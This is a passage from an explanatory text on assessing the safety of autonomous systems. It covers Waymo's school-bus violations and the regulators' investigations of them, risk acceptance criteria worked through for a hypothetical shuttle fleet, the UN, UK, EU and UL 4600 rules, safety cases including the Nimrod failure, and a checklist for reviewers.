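The fix did not end the violations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations by late January 2026, out of about two dozen in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a violation on 12 January. A Waymo car without passengers stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No",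 and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

The car had stopped correctly, but a wrong answer from the assistant, which was meant to be a safeguard, set it moving again. The NTSB did not explain the mistake in its preliminary account. In STPA terms, the unsafe control action was the same as before the recall, but the cause was different. If the car can reliably detect an extended stop arm, a rule to stay stopped while it detects one, whatever the assistant answers, could guard against both causes. Recognising the signals may also have been difficult. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the Austin school district in December to review data collection on light patterns and conditions.

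Some violations may also have happened before the August update, in which case the new prediction method could not have caused them. Blad reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025 but does not give their dates.

Waymo says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, and cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. But comparing them requires knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus, and the reports do not include those numbers.

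The Austin district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were getting on and off buses. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. CBS reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused. In two later recalls, the company restricted its operations while it worked on a permanent fix. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits in the first because its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving in the second because they might enter closed construction zones.

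In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the school bus fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying "a majority of incidents" occurred after the remedy date. CBS had counted only a few such cases by January, so NHTSA's total must include many later incidents or cover a different set of cases. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are on the road.

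## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable and the assessment can be trusted

The shuttle team's model predicts one collision with a pedestrian every 13 months. If one in 50 of these collisions is fatal at the shuttles' low speeds, the fleet will kill someone about once every 54 years. The team cannot calculate whether a city should accept that rate. The National Academies report defines tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a particular context, to be settled jointly by engineers, companies, regulators and the public. That level can change as a technology matures. For example, the Wright brothers accepted a risk that no airline could impose on its passengers today.

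### Four criteria

Most acceptance criteria are versions of four ideas.

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a principle from British law, means that the operator keeps adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth.
- "At least as good as the existing system" compares the shuttles with the service they replace. This is a demanding comparison if they replace buses with professional drivers.
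- A positive risk balance means that fewer people come to harm overall than if human drivers had done the same driving, even if some people are worse off.
- A fixed ceiling is a rate of harm that the system must not exceed, whatever it replaces.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable risk. An annex gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure, though manufacturers may use another measure. If the shuttles average 15 km/h, including stops, the fleet operates for about 122,000 hours a year. The indicative figure would then allow 0.012 deaths a year, or one every 82 years. The shuttles would exceed that rate, with one death every 54 years.

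If human drivers covering the same distance on the same streets would kill someone every 40 years, the shuttles cause about a quarter fewer deaths and pass the positive risk balance test. An operator who wants to launch will prefer that test, so the team should choose its criterion before it knows the result.

It also matters whether the ceiling is set per hour or per kilometre. If the shuttles averaged 10 km/h and still killed one person every 54 years, they would almost meet the hourly ceiling without saving anyone, because they would spend more hours covering the same distance. The slower speed would not bring them closer to meeting a ceiling per kilometre.

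ALARP can require further risk reduction even from a fleet that passes both tests. A camera that misses half as many pedestrians in fog would roughly halve the predicted deaths, preventing about 0.009 a year. If the operator values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is worth about $90,000 a year, not counting injuries. The operator should clearly buy the cameras if they cost $50,000 a year. At $250,000, the cost is almost three times the benefit, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is "grossly" more.

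All of these results are uncertain because the model is uncertain. With the limited number of sensor trials alone, the estimated risk ranges from one death every 150 years to one every 27 years. The fleet passes both numerical tests at the lower risk and fails both at the higher one.

### What an average hides

A fleet can reduce total harm and still make some people less safe. In this invented comparison, human drivers and shuttles cover the same distance on the same streets.

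| People injured per year | Human drivers | Shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Pedestrians | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Injuries fall by 55% overall, but injuries to pedestrians rise by 80%. Passengers choose to ride and benefit from the service, while many of the pedestrians have no say in it. A city could apply the "at least as good" standard to each group separately, and the shuttles would then fail. The same problem can arise between districts if the foggy riverside bears most of the risk.

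One death every 54 years and ten deaths at once every 540 years also have the same average. Some industries therefore set a separate, stricter limit on how often accidents with many deaths can happen. Such accidents are more plausible for a fleet with shared software than for human drivers.

### What the rules require in late 2026

Five documents show how differently regulators and standards bodies approach the question. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO/TS 5083 is an international technical specification for automated driving. The other three are the new UN rules on automated driving systems, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the EU's Machinery Regulation.

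| Document | Force | Main demand | Method of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | voluntary | a safety case that covers a long list of topics, with independent assessment and indicators from operation | open |
| ISO/TS 5083 | voluntary | safe design, verification and validation of Level 3 and 4 vehicles | guidance that builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |
| UN rules | depends on each country | audited safety management, a safety case, credible tests and monitoring in service | open |
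| UK Act | binding | safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers, and better road safety overall | open |
| EU Machinery Regulation | binding from January 2027, but not for ordinary road vehicles | a risk assessment that includes foreseeable changes in self-evolving behaviour | open |

None of these regulations and standards makes STPA, a Bayesian network or any other advanced method compulsory. The older UN regulation on automated lane keeping is typical. It names FMEA, fault trees and STPA as possible methods and accepts similar ones. But standard practice cannot meet some of the requirements. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer of a warehouse robot to consider, as far as it is foreseeable, how the robot may behave after a year of learning, and an FMEA of the robot as sold does not cover this. A worksheet also cannot replace the monitoring that UL 4600 and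 the UN rules require.

The UN rules are the newest. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted them in two votes on the same day in June 2026, because two international agreements cover vehicle rules. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not part of it and voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027. A country in the 1958 agreement can still opt out by declaring that it disagrees with the regulation or does not intend to apply it, according to the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

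According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. For example, the draft requires that the system's driving not cause a collision, but gives no rate at which failures become unacceptable. In minutes of the UN sessions reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

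"Competent and careful" is a higher standard than the average driver. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths as average ones, they would kill someone every 80 years on the shuttle routes, and the shuttles would not meet the standard. But nobody has a record of how competent and careful drivers perform as a group. Thieme and colleagues note that drivers' behaviour varies with age, experience and country, while nuclear plant operators follow procedures and are easier to describe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to let each manufacturer explain how it defines and applies the concept, without presuming that any approach is better than another. One manufacturer could compare crash rates while another compared the vehicle's reactions with a model of a careful driver, and they could reach different verdicts on the same vehicle.

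The guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives September as the date for submitting a refined version. ISO 21448 leaves a similar gap. Burton and McDermid criticise the standard for giving no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for deciding when few enough unknown triggering conditions remain.

The effect of the UN rules in the United States is uncertain. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas EU authorities must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline to incorporate the global regulation if it gives written notice of its reason. Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations, but expects the text to influence what American regulators regard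 as credible evidence. China, by contrast, plans a national regulation based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one broad claim down into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. For the shuttles, one of the smaller claims might be "a shuttle will not drive off with a person underneath". Its support could come from three parts of the assessment:

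1. The STPA supplies the accident scenario and the requirement that a shuttle stays still until a camera check and a remote assistant have both cleared it to move.
2. Tests and estimates supply numbers. If the camera check misses one trapped person in 20 and the assistant one in 100, both miss one in 2,000.
3. Monitoring shows whether those numbers still apply. The assistant's error rate rises to one in five when other shuttles are waiting, and both checks then miss one person in 100. The operator therefore tracks requests per shuttle and limits the service before a backlog builds up.

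Writing the argument down this way also helps a critic, who might notice that a dirty lens could make both checks fail at once if the assistant is watching video from the same camera.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its engineers used bow-tie diagrams for hazards and Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing claims and evidence as a tree. They added monitoring during operation and verified the neural networks that interpret the sonar images. The report also describes a drone for inspecting mines, where there is no GPS. Its engineers identified hazards such as hitting a wall or causing an explosion, and derived safety requirements from them. They then gathered evidence, in a laboratory and a simulated mine, that the drone could fly back and land safely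 if it lost its signal.

More than one organisation may have to make the case. For low-speed automated vehicles, HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes that the manufacturer submit a safety case for the system and the operator submit one for its deployment. With the shuttles, the manufacturer may assume that an assistant answers within a minute, which would not hold in a power cut. The operator may assume that a waiting shuttle is always safe, which would not hold if it stopped across a fire station exit. Each case can still look sound to its own reviewers, so the connection between the two needs attention.

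A safety case can also give false confidence. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, completed shortly before, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. They had also left many hazards unresolved. A safety case is meant to persuade, so its writers can easily come to look only for evidence that the system is safe.

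A long argument can also be unreliable even when a reader who checks its steps one at a time finds each one convincing. If a claim depends on ten independent steps that are each 90% likely to be right, the probability that all ten are right is only about 35%.

Evidence can also be sound for the environment it was gathered in but not apply where the system will operate. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm, designed to catch space debris, that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation. Tests on physical hardware exposed limitations that the simulation had not shown. According to UN News (2026), the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict criteria for credibility.

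### How far assessments agree

Competent teams assessing the same installation should get roughly the same answer, but in two European Commission exercises they disagreed widely. Both exercises used chemical plants, which have a much longer record than autonomous systems. From 1988 to 1990, 11 teams independently assessed the same ammonia storage facility, and about a decade later seven teams did the same for another ammonia plant in the ASSURANCE project. Some of their estimates for the same kind of accident differed by orders of magnitude. The teams had chosen different failure data, models and assumptions about what the accident would involve.

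With a spread that large, whether the shuttle fleet passes would depend almost entirely on which team made the estimate. Another team's estimate could be ten times lower, at one death every 540 years, and the fleet would pass easily, or ten times higher, at one every five years, and it would fail every test.

Testing whether an assessment is right requires comparing its predictions with what happens, since teams can agree and still be wrong. The International HRA Empirical Study did this for human error in nuclear control rooms. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict how operators would handle simulated emergencies, and researchers then observed 14 crews in a simulator in Halden, Norway. Accuracy varied between methods, and a follow-up study with American crews also found differences between teams that used the same method.

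The shuttle operator could run a similar test on its remote assistants. Before a drill, the analysts would write down how many assistants they expect to overlook a person under a shuttle, with and without a backlog. The drill would then directly check the 1% and 20% error rates, though assistants who know they are in a drill may pay more attention than usual.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer cannot repeat the whole assessment, but can test the parts where an error would change the decision.

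1. *Compare the scope with the real service.* The reviewer checks that the software version, streets, weather, fleet size and staffing in the assessment match what the operator plans to run. An assessment of 50 shuttles with two assistants is not valid for 100 shuttles with two assistants. It should also include people outside the vehicles and the organisations that the shuttles depend on, such as the mobile network.

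2. *List the assumptions that nobody has tested.* The reviewer then changes each one and sees whether the verdict changes. For example, the model assumes that one pedestrian in ten fails to get out of the way. Experts guessed this figure. If it is really one in five, the fleet will kill someone every 27 years, and the shuttles will be more dangerous than the human drivers they were supposed to beat. The operator then needs better evidence for that number, or a design that works without it.

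3. *Find out how independent the earlier reviewers were.* This means asking who paid them, whether they saw the raw data, and whether they could have stopped the launch. Thieme and colleagues report a view from an earlier workshop that technical specialists are optimistic by nature. An outside reviewer who sees only the finished safety case may share that optimism, because the team has already selected the evidence.

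4. *Have a second team look for hazards with another method.* Suppose the first team found 40 hazards with a HAZOP, the second found 30 with STPA, and 20 appear on both lists. The teams have found 50 different hazards. If they worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, which leaves about ten that neither team found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards. They also have to describe hazards at the same level of detail, or the overlap means little.

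5. *Ask another team to recalculate one important result without seeing the first answer.* For the shuttles, this could be the probability that both sensors miss a pedestrian. If the two results differ by a factor of ten, the reviewer should find out which assumption causes the difference before accepting either.

6. *Compare the predictions with incidents.* The model predicts about 0.92 collisions with pedestrians a year. If it were right, four or more in the first year would happen only about once in 70 such years, so four collisions would be strong evidence against it. A year without any would be weak evidence in its favour. It would happen 40% of the time if the prediction were right and 16% of the time if the true rate were twice as high. The reviewer should also check whether the assessment included the sequence of events behind each incident. A single collision fits the predicted rate,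 but if it happened in a way that appears nowhere in the hazard analysis, the team has to reopen that analysis.
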